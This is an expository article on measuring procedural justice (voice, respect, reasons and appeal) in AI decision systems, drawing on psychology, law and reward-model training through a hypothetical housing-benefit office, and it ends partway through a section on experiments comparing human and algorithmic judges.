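# Measuring voice, respect and fair procedure in AI decision systems

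## Why scoring outcomes leaves out how people are treated

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or shape many decisions about people. Lenders use them to score loan applications, and courts use them to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) describes how employers use them to filter job applicants, assign tasks and evaluate work. Researchers mostly judge these systems by outcome scores, such as accuracy or error rate, which measure only the decision.

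People affected by a decision care about more than its outcome. They also care whether they could state their case, whether the decision-maker treated them with respect and gave them reasons, and whether they could appeal. Psychologists and lawyers study these concerns as procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made. For AI systems, the practical question is whether anyone can define these qualities precisely, have people rate them, score them automatically and build them into a model's training.

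### Two systems with the same decisions

A hypothetical housing office receives 1,000 claims for housing benefit, of which 600 are valid under the rules and 400 are not. System A grants 540 of the valid claims and 40 of the invalid ones, and refuses the other 420. Each refused claimant receives only a code.

System B grants and refuses exactly the same claims. Before it decides, however, it invites the claimant to make a statement, restates what it has understood and asks for corrections. With a refusal it gives reasons and offers an appeal. To keep the comparison clean, count only first decisions, before any appeal, and suppose that the statements tipped none of them. (That leaves open whether System B weighed the statements or merely collected them, which the decisions alone cannot settle.)

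Both systems decide 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so both are 90 per cent accurate. Both wrongly refuse 60 of the 600 people who qualify and wrongly pay 40 of the 400 who do not.

Measures of group fairness cannot distinguish the systems either. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, sort the common statistical measures into three families. "Independence" requires the same rate of grants in every group. "Separation" requires the same rate of grants in every group among valid claims, and also among invalid ones. "Sufficiency" requires that granted claims be equally likely to be valid in every group, and that refused claims be too. All three depend only on the joint distribution of the claimant's group, the claim's validity and the decision. That distribution is the same for both systems, because they make the same decision on every claim and do not affect the claimant's group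 or the claim's validity. No measure that depends on it alone can distinguish System A from System B, however many claims are sampled.

Carey and Wu mention a related weakness of independence. An office could select carefully from one group and at random from another, yet still accept both at the same rate. Error rates would reveal the random selection but not the missing hearing, because System A makes no more mistakes than System B.

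It is hard to say how far research leans towards outcomes. Robert and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2008 to 2019 on designing fair AI for workplaces and found that 18 dealt with distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) still describes most research on algorithmic fairness as comparing predicted outcomes across groups. But the review covers a small sample from one field, and neither work surveys the evaluation of AI as a whole.

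### What a reward model learns from

An evaluation runs a system on a set of cases and scores its behaviour. Developers use the scores to compare systems or decide on a release. They also use scores in training. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score responses, and developers train another model to produce responses that score highly.

The usual recipe starts from pairs. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a hidden positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item a to item b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Replacing each strength p by e^r, where the score r may be any number, gives the standard formula:

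P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

Training fits the reward model r to the recorded choices. *HPS* (2025) defines the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

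Preference data depend on what the raters saw. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a preference record as a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the choice between them. Developers can use such records to train a reward model or to adjust the language model directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two responses side by side and marked their overall preference on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, so even a rater's own preference is a noisy signal.

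Instructions to raters can list specific criteria and still leave out respect for the people a response affects. In a check on an already trained model, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three non-expert raters compare 150 anonymised pairs of responses on instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. Leaving out respect is reasonable enough for ordinary requests to a chatbot, where nobody is making a decision about another person.

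If such a rater compared the two refusals from the housing office, she might well prefer System B's because it explains itself and reads more courteously. A reward model trained on her choice could then learn to score courteous refusals higher, so pairwise preferences can capture some of what accuracy misses. But she reads as an observer, not as the decision subject, the person the system decides about. She sees only the refusal and not the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to it, so she cannot tell whether System B asked for a statement before it decided or whether a correction ever reached the file. She would give the same label to a letter offering an appeal that nobody staffs as to one offering a real appeal. Her single label also combines all her reasons for choosing. The developer decides what to show her, and could show her the full exchange instead.

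### Process values

A process value is a value that a decision procedure can uphold or violate whatever its result. Robert Summers set out the idea at length in a 1974 *Cornell Law Review* essay, *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes*. He complained that modern societies give far more attention to judging results than to judging processes.

Summers imagines a state whose police have lost faith in the courts. They seize suspects, "convict" them and punish them on their own authority, breaking into homes and sometimes using torture. They often punish innocent people, so the process is a bad way to get good results. Summers argues that the process would still be bad if the police made hardly any mistakes, because it is biased, inhumane and degrading and invades people's privacy.

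He sets three conditions for calling something a process value. Features of a legal process must be able to serve the value; the process must be able to realise it while it runs, not only in its results; and the value must be able to make a feature worth having regardless of the feature's effect on results. His examples include participation, procedural rationality, humaneness and respect for individual dignity.

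The same feature can be good in both ways, and Summers draws up a table to separate them. One row concerns a rule that officials must decide a welfare claim within 30 days. The rule brings early help to people who turn out to need it, which is a good result, and it also serves timeliness, which he lists as a process value. System B's features divide along the same lines:

| What System B does | How it may improve decisions | Why it may matter in itself |
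|---|---|---|
| Invites a statement | Brings out facts that the form omits | The claimant takes part in a decision about her own life |
| Restates it for correction | Catches misunderstandings before they do harm | The claimant keeps control of her own account |
| Gives reasons | Helps claimants and officials to spot mistakes | The claimant can understand what has happened to her |
| Offers an appeal | Can reverse wrong refusals | The claimant has standing to answer back |

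People's reactions are harder to classify. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a finding, replicated in legal, medical and economic settings, that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. Summers counts public confidence and the parties' acceptance of a decision among the side effects of a process, and so among its results. On this view, the finding gives an office a reason to adopt System B as a means to acceptance, but an office that only wanted fewer complaints would have the same reason.

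Summers argues that fair procedure has value beyond producing better decisions and calmer claimants, and he points to rules that people keep even though they make results worse. A ban on forcibly pumping drug suspects' stomachs, for example, can mean losing the only evidence of guilt, but it respects the suspect's dignity. A sceptic can reply that pain and fear are bad consequences too, and that a broad enough count of consequences would include them. Summers also supposes, without offering data, that most citizens of a democracy would rather govern themselves somewhat worse than have others govern them somewhat better. He concedes that two people who apply his method may end up with different lists of values, that the values are not absolute, and that some may be widely recognised only in Western democracies. His case rests on considered judgements about examples, and experiments are needed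 to find out whether people share those judgements when the decision-maker is a machine.

A fair process does not make a wrong decision right. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that guarantees it, as when the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece. Imperfect procedural justice has such a standard, but the procedure can fail to meet it, as even a careful criminal trial can. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and a result is just because people actually carried out a fair procedure.

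Housing benefit resembles the trial because rules settle who qualifies. The 60 wrongly refused claimants therefore have a complaint against System B as well as System A, no matter how politely System B refused them. Discretionary payments would be different. Summers notes that when the standards for a result are unclear or the facts can't be checked, the quality of the process may be the only thing left to judge.

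### What "process" means in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already use the word "process" in ways that have little to do with a hearing. In work on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a process reward model scores each intermediate step of a solution for correctness, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. If Systems A and B both worked through the benefit rules without error, a process reward model would give both full marks, although only one of them had let the claimant speak.

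In fairness research, process fairness concerns the information that goes into a decision. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its input features fair to use. The researchers asked 200 American crowd workers about each feature in two datasets, one on predicting reoffending in Florida and one on police stops in New York. The workers judged whether a feature was fair to use at all, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to receive a false high-risk prediction. If 150 of 200 people accepted every feature that the housing office uses, the score would be 0.75. Adding a feature could lower the score but never raise it. Systems A and B would get the same score because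 they use the same features.

Later work moved from the inputs to the logic that combines them. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a list of features doesn't show how a model decides, and defines procedural fairness as consistent decision logic across individuals or groups. Popoola and Sheppard turn a similar idea into a test. They match each loan applicant with a real person from the other demographic group who has similar finances and the same true outcome, then compare how much each feature contributed to the two predictions. Two applicants might both get a loan, one mainly for credit score and income and the other mainly for employment history and collateral. They found substantial differences of this kind in models that passed the usual outcome checks, so the test catches a real procedural defect that outcome scores miss. But it would still give Systems A and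 B the same rating if both ran the same model.

Lawyers use "procedural justice" more broadly. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, call the feature-based usage "narrow and misguided". They argue that procedural justice in law seeks just outcomes through iterative processes and scrutiny of the governance structures that guide decision-makers. An analyst should therefore examine the system around the algorithm, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether its operators exercised due diligence. The objection to the name is sound, but the feature-based work is still relevant. Consistency is part of procedural justice in the psychological literature on which Popoola and Sheppard draw, and a claimant may reasonably resent the use of facts about her that are irrelevant to her claim. However, the feature-based measures do not account for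 the claimant as someone who speaks, listens and objects.

The third sense of "process", the treatment of the person, is the one at issue between Systems A and B. It includes voice (the opportunity to state one's case to the decision-maker), interpersonal fairness (polite and respectful treatment) and informational fairness (honest, clear and sufficient reasons). Robert and colleagues use a workplace example to show that a person can receive one of these without the others. A woman believes that her employer underpays her. The employer may or may not give her a fair way to appeal, and her manager may begin to treat her rudely because she appealed. A system can also give reasons without allowing an appeal. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) warns that explanations may do little to give decision subjects a voice unless they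 come with a way to contest the decision. If the housing office kept System B's reasons but dropped its appeal, a refused claimant would know why she had lost but have no way to respond.

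## How psychologists define and measure voice, respect and fair procedure

A claimant refused by System B loses exactly as much money as one refused by System A, but she may think better of the office. Psychologists have tested this kind of question experimentally since the early 1970s. Before then, most of them studied fairness through equity theory, which Menke (1990), in *Voice Content*, summarizes as a comparison of ratios. According to the theory, people compare what they get out of an exchange with what they put in, and feel distress when somebody else gets more for the same contribution. Procedure is not part of that comparison, so equity theory gives no reason to expect different reactions to the two refusals.

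### Control over the process and over the decision

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker challenged this view with laboratory simulations of legal disputes, collected in a 1975 book. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the book, say its experiments compared two kinds of trial. In the adversary trial of English and American law, each side collects and presents its own evidence through a representative. In the inquisitorial trial of continental Europe, the court does much of the investigating. In both, someone other than the parties decides the case.

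Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, which is a disputing party's control over the verdict, from process control, which is control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. An adversary trial gives the parties a good deal of process control but no decision control. In 1977, the psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice" (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015, *Procedural Justice*). He took the word from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had used it for dissatisfied customers' complaining instead of leaving.

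In a 1974 experiment, Walker, Thibaut and two colleagues varied the procedure and the result independently. Participants rated a result as fairer when it favoured them, as equity theory would suggest. They also rated it as fairer when it came from an adversary procedure, and this increase was separate from the effect of winning.

Another experiment from the same year compared five procedures: bargaining with no third party, a judge who investigated alone, a judge with one investigator, a judge with an investigator for each side, and the adversary trial. According to Menke, participants liked the adversary trial best and bargaining least. This counts against the view that people simply want as much power over the outcome as they can get, because the bargainers kept all of it. However, bargaining in this experiment could end only in all or nothing, which may itself have put people off. A later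 study in several countries found the same preference for the adversary trial, whichever kind of court people had at home.

The housing office fits this scheme. System B gives a claimant some process control, because she can add a statement and correct the office's summary of it. The office keeps decision control. System A only lets her fill in the boxes on the form. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues had such cases in mind when they noted in *Procedure* that American courts and policymakers were reassessing virtually every procedure for allocating government benefits. They argued that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants see them.

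Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation for why people want process control without decision control. They argued that a party who can present her evidence indirectly influences the verdict, and that she values the hearing because it makes a fair result more likely.

### Leventhal's six rules

Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how groups share out rewards, thought that people consider much more than control when they judge a procedure. In 1980 he proposed six rules they might use. The right-hand column of the table applies each rule to housing benefit.

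| Rule | What it requires | At the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone and over time | Claimants with the same circumstances go through the same steps, in March as in October |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest and no blind preconceptions | No official earns a bonus for refusals or presumes that young claimants are lying |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | The office checks rent and income against current records |
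| Correctability | Opportunities to modify or reverse wrong decisions | A working appeal can recover some of the 60 wrongful refusals |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | The office hears the claimant before it decides |
| Ethicality | Compatibility with people's moral standards | The office does not trick claimants into admissions |

System A could do as well as System B on consistency and bias suppression, but it falls short on correctability and on representativeness, the rule under which most researchers place voice. The rules can also conflict. An interview that follows each claimant's own story may bring out better information, but then no two claimants will go through quite the same procedure.

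Leventhal had little research to build on, and Bobocel and Gosse describe most of his ideas as speculative. Later work supported many of them. In 1986, Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair. They mentioned consistent standards and the chance to appeal, as well as two-way communication, which is not on Leventhal's list. Leventhal expected people to weight the rules differently in different settings, so his list does not provide a formula for an overall score.

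On the question of motive he agreed with Thibaut and Walker that people care about fair procedures because they make fair outcomes more likely.

### Treatment and explanation

An official can follow all six rules and still treat the claimant rudely. In 1986, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag named this side of fairness interactional justice. They described an allocation as a procedure that leads to an interaction and then an outcome, and argued that people judge the fairness of each. They used business students' accounts of looking for jobs to derive four criteria for the interaction: truthfulness, respect, propriety of questions and justification. A benefits officer would breach them by lying about the waiting time, mocking the claimant's accent, asking about her love life when it is irrelevant to her claim, or refusing the claim without giving a reason.

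Bies and Debra Shapiro then tested the effect of justification. Business students read cases about a manager's questionable conduct, and half of them also read an excuse for it. Those who read the excuse rated the manager as fairer. In a follow-up, students recalled a time when a boss had turned down a request. The more adequate they found the boss's explanation, the fairer they thought him and the less anger they reported. People who already like a boss may remember his explanations more favorably, but the experiment with the cases avoids this problem. In that experiment, the excuse alone made the manager look fairer, although his conduct was the same in both versions. This should worry anyone who wants to score explanations by how well people receive them.

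Psychologists argued for years over whether interactional justice was separate from procedural justice or part of it. Bies and Moag preferred to use "procedural" only for the formal structure of a decision, though they accepted that people often know a procedure only through the person who carries it out. They suggested that rudeness damages the procedure's reputation only when people blame the organisation for it and not just the individual. In 1993, Greenberg proposed splitting interactional justice into informational and interpersonal fairness. Most later questionnaires use four parts, these two plus procedural and distributive fairness.

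### Procedure as a sign of standing

By the late 1980s the instrumental account of why people want a fair hearing looked incomplete. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in a group. A claimant can take her council's request for her side of the story as some evidence that it regards her as a full member of the community, and receiving only a code as some evidence that it does not. Lind and Tyler called this the group-value model, and expected this motive to operate alongside the instrumental one.

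Tyler and Lind extended the model in 1992 to explain perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe the three judgements underlying the extended model. "Trust in benevolence" is a person's belief that the authority is willing to consider their needs and tries to be fair. "Status recognition" is the feeling that the authority has treated them with the dignity and respect due to a full member of the group. "Neutrality" is the belief that the authority bases its decisions on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. Neutrality overlaps with Leventhal's rules on bias and accuracy. Trust in benevolence is new and concerns the decision-maker's motives.

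If the model is right, how an authority decides should affect people's view of the authority, while what they get should mainly affect their satisfaction with the particular result. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed research that supports this. It also found, across 45 samples, that procedure matters more to people's reactions when the outcome is poor. A survey of all 1,000 claimants at the housing office would therefore be a weak test of System B, because 580 of them got the money. It would be better to survey the 420 whom the office refused.

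In the four studies of *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, people who were less accepting of large power differences between authorities and subordinates put more weight on how an authority treated them, while those who were more accepting put more weight on whether the outcome favoured them. Residents of two towns could therefore rate the same office differently even if it treated them identically.

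### Voice before and after a decision

The instrumental and group-value accounts both predict that people will rate a procedure as fairer if it gives them a voice. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to let people voice their views without giving them any influence over the decision.

Folger's 1977 experiment established the basic effect with children. Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2018), in *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions*, describe how ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that a "manager", a boy of the same age, then divided. Only some of the boys could tell the manager which division they preferred. Among boys who received less than the manager, those with a voice were more satisfied with their share. The boys also rated the voice procedure as fairer, whether they received less than the manager or the same amount. Folger and his colleagues later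 named the gain in satisfaction the "fair process effect".

Voice may also make people feel more injustice if they have no influence on the decision, according to a 1985 warning from Tyler and two colleagues that Menke cites. Grocke and colleagues saw signs of this in very young children. They had 160 three- and five-year-olds play a game with two puppets in which the group had to choose between an equal division of stickers and one that left the child with the fewest. The puppets always chose the unequal division. In different versions of the game, they ignored the child, asked for the child's opinion, asked and gave a reason for disagreeing, or asked, gave a reason and then asked the child to agree.

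Children of both ages protested least when the puppets sought their agreement. When the puppets ignored them, the three-year-olds protested less than the five-year-olds, perhaps because they did not expect a say. But they protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion, which the researchers suggest was because the puppets then disregarded it. Each combination of age and treatment had only 20 children. The researchers also dropped three children who kept refusing to agree, which removed some likely protesters from the agreement group. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that asking for people's views can only help.

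The best-known attempt to separate voice from influence is an experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990. Students did a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some gave their views before she set it, some gave them only afterwards, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it as less fair, but still fairer than students who had no say did.

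The group that spoke afterwards gave higher ratings than the silent group, even though the goal was already fixed, so influence alone cannot explain why people value voice. Speaking beforehand raised ratings further, which suggests that influence counts as well. The students' sense of control accounted for part of the effect of voice but not all of it. These results fit Lind and Tyler's expectation of two motives better than an explanation based on either motive alone.

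This interpretation depends on the students having understood that it was too late to affect the decision. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite research showing that participants who speak after a decision often believe they still might affect it. They took a more direct approach, asking people about their chances before announcing any result. In their first experiment, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, knowing that a judge would award five dollars to each student in the more creative half. Some then explained in writing why their ideas were creative. The experimenter told the others that she was skipping this step and had them write about their home town instead.

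Students with a voice were more confident of winning, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), even though only half of those present could win. So voice raises people's hopes, as Thibaut and Walker supposed. But confidence was almost unrelated to perceived fairness, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After a second experiment, Hildreth and colleagues concluded that hope of winning explains part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness, and that people also value voice for other reasons.

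The group without voice in that first experiment knew that students normally got to explain their work, because the experimenter had announced it. Researchers in this field commonly do this, and it sharpens the contrast. Claimants under System A haven't heard of any such opportunity, so they may be less resentful than the laboratory results suggest, at least until they talk to someone whose claim went through System B. To allow for this, Hildreth and colleagues included a group in their second experiment who had no voice and were told nothing about it.

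Having a voice can mean having the opportunity to speak or actually speaking. *Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. A claimant who leaves System B's statement box blank may still value having had it, and an office that only counted the statements it received would miss this.

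How people are treated affects how fair a procedure seems to them, separately from their influence on the decision. Menke had 104 students react to a simulated performance appraisal, varying how fairly the appraiser treated them and how much their comments seemed likely to count. Fairer treatment and more apparent influence both made the procedure seem fairer.

### Colquitt's four-part questionnaire

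Early researchers wrote new questions for each study, and many mixed the formal procedure with the manners of the person running it. Bobocel and Gosse point out that Tyler and Folger's 1980 study of citizens' encounters with the police measured procedural justice mainly by how respectfully officers had treated people. A high score could largely reflect the officers' good manners. In a 2001 paper, *On the Dimensionality of Organizational Justice*, the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt set out to measure the different parts of justice separately. His questionnaire has 20 items, which people answer on a five-point scale from "to a small extent" to "to a large extent". The researcher fills in the decision being studied. The items below are paraphrases.

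| Part | Number of items | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 7 | Could you express your views? Were the procedures consistent? Could you appeal? |
| Distributive | 4 | Does the outcome reflect your effort? Is it justified, given your performance? |
| Interpersonal | 4 | Did he or she treat you politely? With dignity? Without improper remarks? |
| Informational | 5 | Was he or she candid? Did he or she explain the procedures thoroughly? |

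The items clearly reflect the theories. The procedural items combine Thibaut and Walker's process control with Leventhal's rules, which Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, describes as broadening their idea. The interpersonal and informational items split Bies and Moag's criteria between them, as Greenberg had suggested. The distributive items come from equity theory, and they suit decisions about pay rises better than decisions about housing benefit, which depend on need rather than effort.

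To show that the items really measure four things, Colquitt used factor analysis. The method treats each answer as the product of a hidden attitude and some noise:

x = λf + e

Here x is a person's answer to an item, f is the hidden attitude (the factor), e is noise, and the loading λ is the strength of the link between attitude and answer. We scale x and f to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and assume that the noise in one item is unrelated to the noise in another. Two items that reflect the same attitude should then correlate at the product of their loadings. If they reflect two different attitudes, their correlation should be that product times the correlation between the attitudes.

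In an invented example where every loading is 0.8, two items about politeness should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If attitudes to politeness and to explanations correlate at 0.6, an item about politeness and one about explanations should correlate at 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.38. If people had one general feeling about the decision instead, every pair of items would correlate at 0.64. The researcher checks which pattern is closer to the correlations in the real answers.

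Colquitt gave the questionnaire to university students and to employees of a car-parts manufacturer, and compared models with one, two, three and four factors. The four-factor model fitted best in both groups. This supports scoring the four parts separately, but it does not show that they are independent, because the model allows the factors to correlate. In the invented example, raising the correlation between the two attitudes from 0.6 to 0.95 would increase the 0.38 to 0.61, which nobody could distinguish from 0.64 in a small sample.

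A 2001 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues pooled the results of 183 studies and found moderate to high correlations between the four parts. Each part still helped to explain people's overall sense of fairness after the others were taken into account, so adding all four into one total loses information. But because the parts overlap, treating them as four separate pieces of evidence counts some of the same goodwill several times.

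Scores on such scales also correlate with other outcomes that organisations care about. Bobocel and Gosse report that procedural justice is associated with greater trust, commitment, cooperation and job performance, and with less theft and sabotage and fewer legal claims. Menke, summarising Lind and Tyler's review, adds greater compliance with laws and judgments. Experiments such as Folger's show that changing a procedure can change reactions to it. Workplace surveys are harder to interpret, because an employee who already trusts her manager may rate his procedures highly for that reason.

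### What it takes to show that a scale measures fairness

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Reliability is a weaker property, which concerns only whether the items agree with one another. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which for items on a common scale is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Hildreth and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.80 for the four items on procedural justice in their first experiment, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5. A respectable alpha would be just as compatible with four items that all measured whether the student liked the experimenter.

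Evidence for construct validity should show that the items cover the concept, that they group as the theory predicts, and that scores change when someone changes what the items are supposed to measure. Colquitt's factor analysis addresses the grouping. The coverage of his procedural scale is weak for anyone mainly interested in voice, because only two of its seven items concern voice, one on expressing views and one on influencing the outcome.

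Suppose a claimant gives System A the lowest mark, 1, on both voice items and on the chance to appeal, but 5 on consistency, lack of bias, accuracy and ethics. Her average is 23/7, or about 3.3, which is above the midpoint of the scale even though she gave voice the lowest mark. An office that wants to measure voice should report the voice items separately from the average.

The housing office could test the third kind of evidence directly. It could randomly assign the claimants it refuses to four versions of System A: the current one, one that adds an invitation to make a statement, one that adds a courteous letter, and one that adds reasons. The grounds for refusal would be the same in all four. If the questionnaire works as intended, the invitation should mainly raise scores on the voice items, the letter the interpersonal score, and the reasons the informational score. If the courteous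 letter raised scores on the voice items as much as the invitation did, those items would be measuring general goodwill.

Even with a good questionnaire, we should expect some spillover from procedural to distributive scores. Thibaut and Walker found that people judged verdicts as fairer when they thought the procedure was fair, so a better procedure may raise the distributive score of a claimant who received nothing. Rewording the items would not remove this spillover, because it comes from how people judge fairness. A high distributive score is therefore poor evidence that the office gave people what they were due.

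### Questionnaires for algorithmic decisions

Colquitt's interpersonal and informational items refer to "he" or "she", the person who carried out the procedure. A claimant refused by software may never have met such a person. Researchers who study perceived fairness in algorithmic systems have kept much of the vocabulary, but recent studies change both what people react to and what they are asked about.

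Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh in two languages. The students judged invented scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, rather than recalling decisions about themselves. The researchers wanted to know how judgements vary with the type of error, the perceived risk and the identity of the user. They also asked which forms of transparency, customisation and control people expect. Such control is closer to adjusting a product's settings than to stating one's case, and few of the scenarios involve anything like a claim that someone hears and decides.

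The change makes sense for consumer apps, and the survey reaches people whom the mostly Western research has neglected. But a student who reads about someone else's ride is an observer. Lind and colleagues use "status recognition" to mean a person's feeling about how an authority has treated them, and a scenario can only ask people to imagine that feeling.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, stay closer to the older theory, keeping the four parts and expecting people to weight them differently. They add the idea of a mental model, a person's picture of what a system contains and how it works. They suggest that people judge an algorithm's fairness mainly against this picture, which may be incomplete or wrong. The framework is at an early stage, and the researchers plan to interview caseworkers, applicants and others before any large survey.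 They see finding a way to record people's mental models as the first step. Their short definition of procedural justice includes transparency, consistency and impartiality but not voice, although they list the right to contest a decision among the things that formal fairness metrics miss.

The more an item depends on a human decision-maker, the less well it works when an AI system makes the decision. Questions about consistency, accurate information and the chance to appeal still make sense because they concern the procedure. The question about expressing one's views also makes sense if the system accepts statements. A question about thorough explanations works too, since a claimant can judge a text without knowing who or what wrote it.

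The interpersonal items are harder to apply to AI systems. System A would score perfectly on avoiding improper remarks because it sends only a code. "Politely" can describe the wording of a letter, but "with respect" usually implies that someone has an attitude towards the claimant, and candour implies that someone could have withheld the truth. Tyler and Lind's trust in benevolence is harder still to apply because it depends on beliefs about motives. Replacing "he or she" with "the system" leaves each respondent to decide what "the system" refers to. One may rate the tone of the letter, another the council that bought the software, and a third the company that built it, and their answers would be averaged together.

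A clearer questionnaire would ask separately about the message and the office behind it. Lindermayr and colleagues have reason to separate the two, because their framework treats a system's properties and the people responsible for it as distinct sources of information about fairness. Any reworded scale would need its own factor analysis. Bies and Moag thought that people sometimes blame rudeness on the individual and not the organisation. With no individual present, interpersonal and procedural ratings might correlate more strongly, and four factors might no longer fit best. Experiments with AI decision-makers have to settle the separate question of whether people want the same things from a machine as from a judge.

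Even a perfect translation would record perceptions of fairness. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say explicitly that they study how fair people believe a decision to be, not any objective definition of justice. Those beliefs are the right subject for many purposes, such as when an office wants to know whether claimants trust it or will accept a refusal without contesting it.

People can judge a procedure to be more or less fair than it is. Rasel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with five styles of explanation in which people's fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome favoured them than on the style. A claimant may rate a careful hearing lower because she lost. She may also give a very high rating to pseudo-voice, in which a decision-maker invites her to speak but has no intention of considering what she says. MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword"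 in the subtitle of *Voice, Control, and Belonging*.

A person's dignity is her standing as someone with her own view who is owed consideration. It raises the same difficulty more sharply, because an office can violate it without her noticing. If System B files every statement unread, a claimant who wrote one will still truthfully report that she could express her views. Lindermayr and colleagues want a fair system to pass both a formal check of the whole algorithmic pipeline and an assessment by the people subject to its decisions. The claimant's answers could satisfy the second test, and the usual group-fairness measures would not detect that her statement went unread either.

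## Whether people value fair procedure in AI decisions for its own sake

If a hearing matters only because it leads to better decisions, its benefits will show up in the decisions, so the housing office could count wrongful refusals and ignore how it treats claimants. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) sets out this argument for assessments of AI systems in general. If evaluators needed to know only what kind of outcomes a procedure leads to, they would only have to measure outcomes and would not need a separate conception of procedural justice.

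Buijsman and Veluwenkamp keep procedural and distributive justice apart because philosophers still disagree about how closely the two are linked. But their discussion also shows how easily a measure of procedure can become a measure of outcomes. An employer who hires by lottery gives everyone the same chance, but this seems unfair because it ignores merit. They suggest that checking whether the people selected go on to perform well might capture this missing procedural fairness. However, that check measures outcomes, and Systems A and B would score the same on it.

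The argument also works only if someone can observe the outcomes. The housing office example assumes that 600 claims are valid, but a real office doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong, and it learns of some only through appeals. Even an office that cared only about results might therefore monitor its hearings instead of waiting for errors to come to light.

Experiments can test whether people value fair procedure only for its results, but they cannot settle whether it has value in itself, which Summers argued about. If people value it only for its results, how much they want a hearing should depend on how much they think it improves decisions, and they should value a right of appeal more when the system makes more mistakes.

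### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to judge a decision about a fictional 25-year-old, John Smith. The study used three stories, and John loses in each. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In another, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, a bank teller died of a heart attack while John was robbing the bank, and John asks for a lighter manslaughter sentence.

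Each participant read one story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable. When an algorithm decided, John's hearing consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Interpretable reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

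The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. The second, in March 2021, had 5,086 and used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

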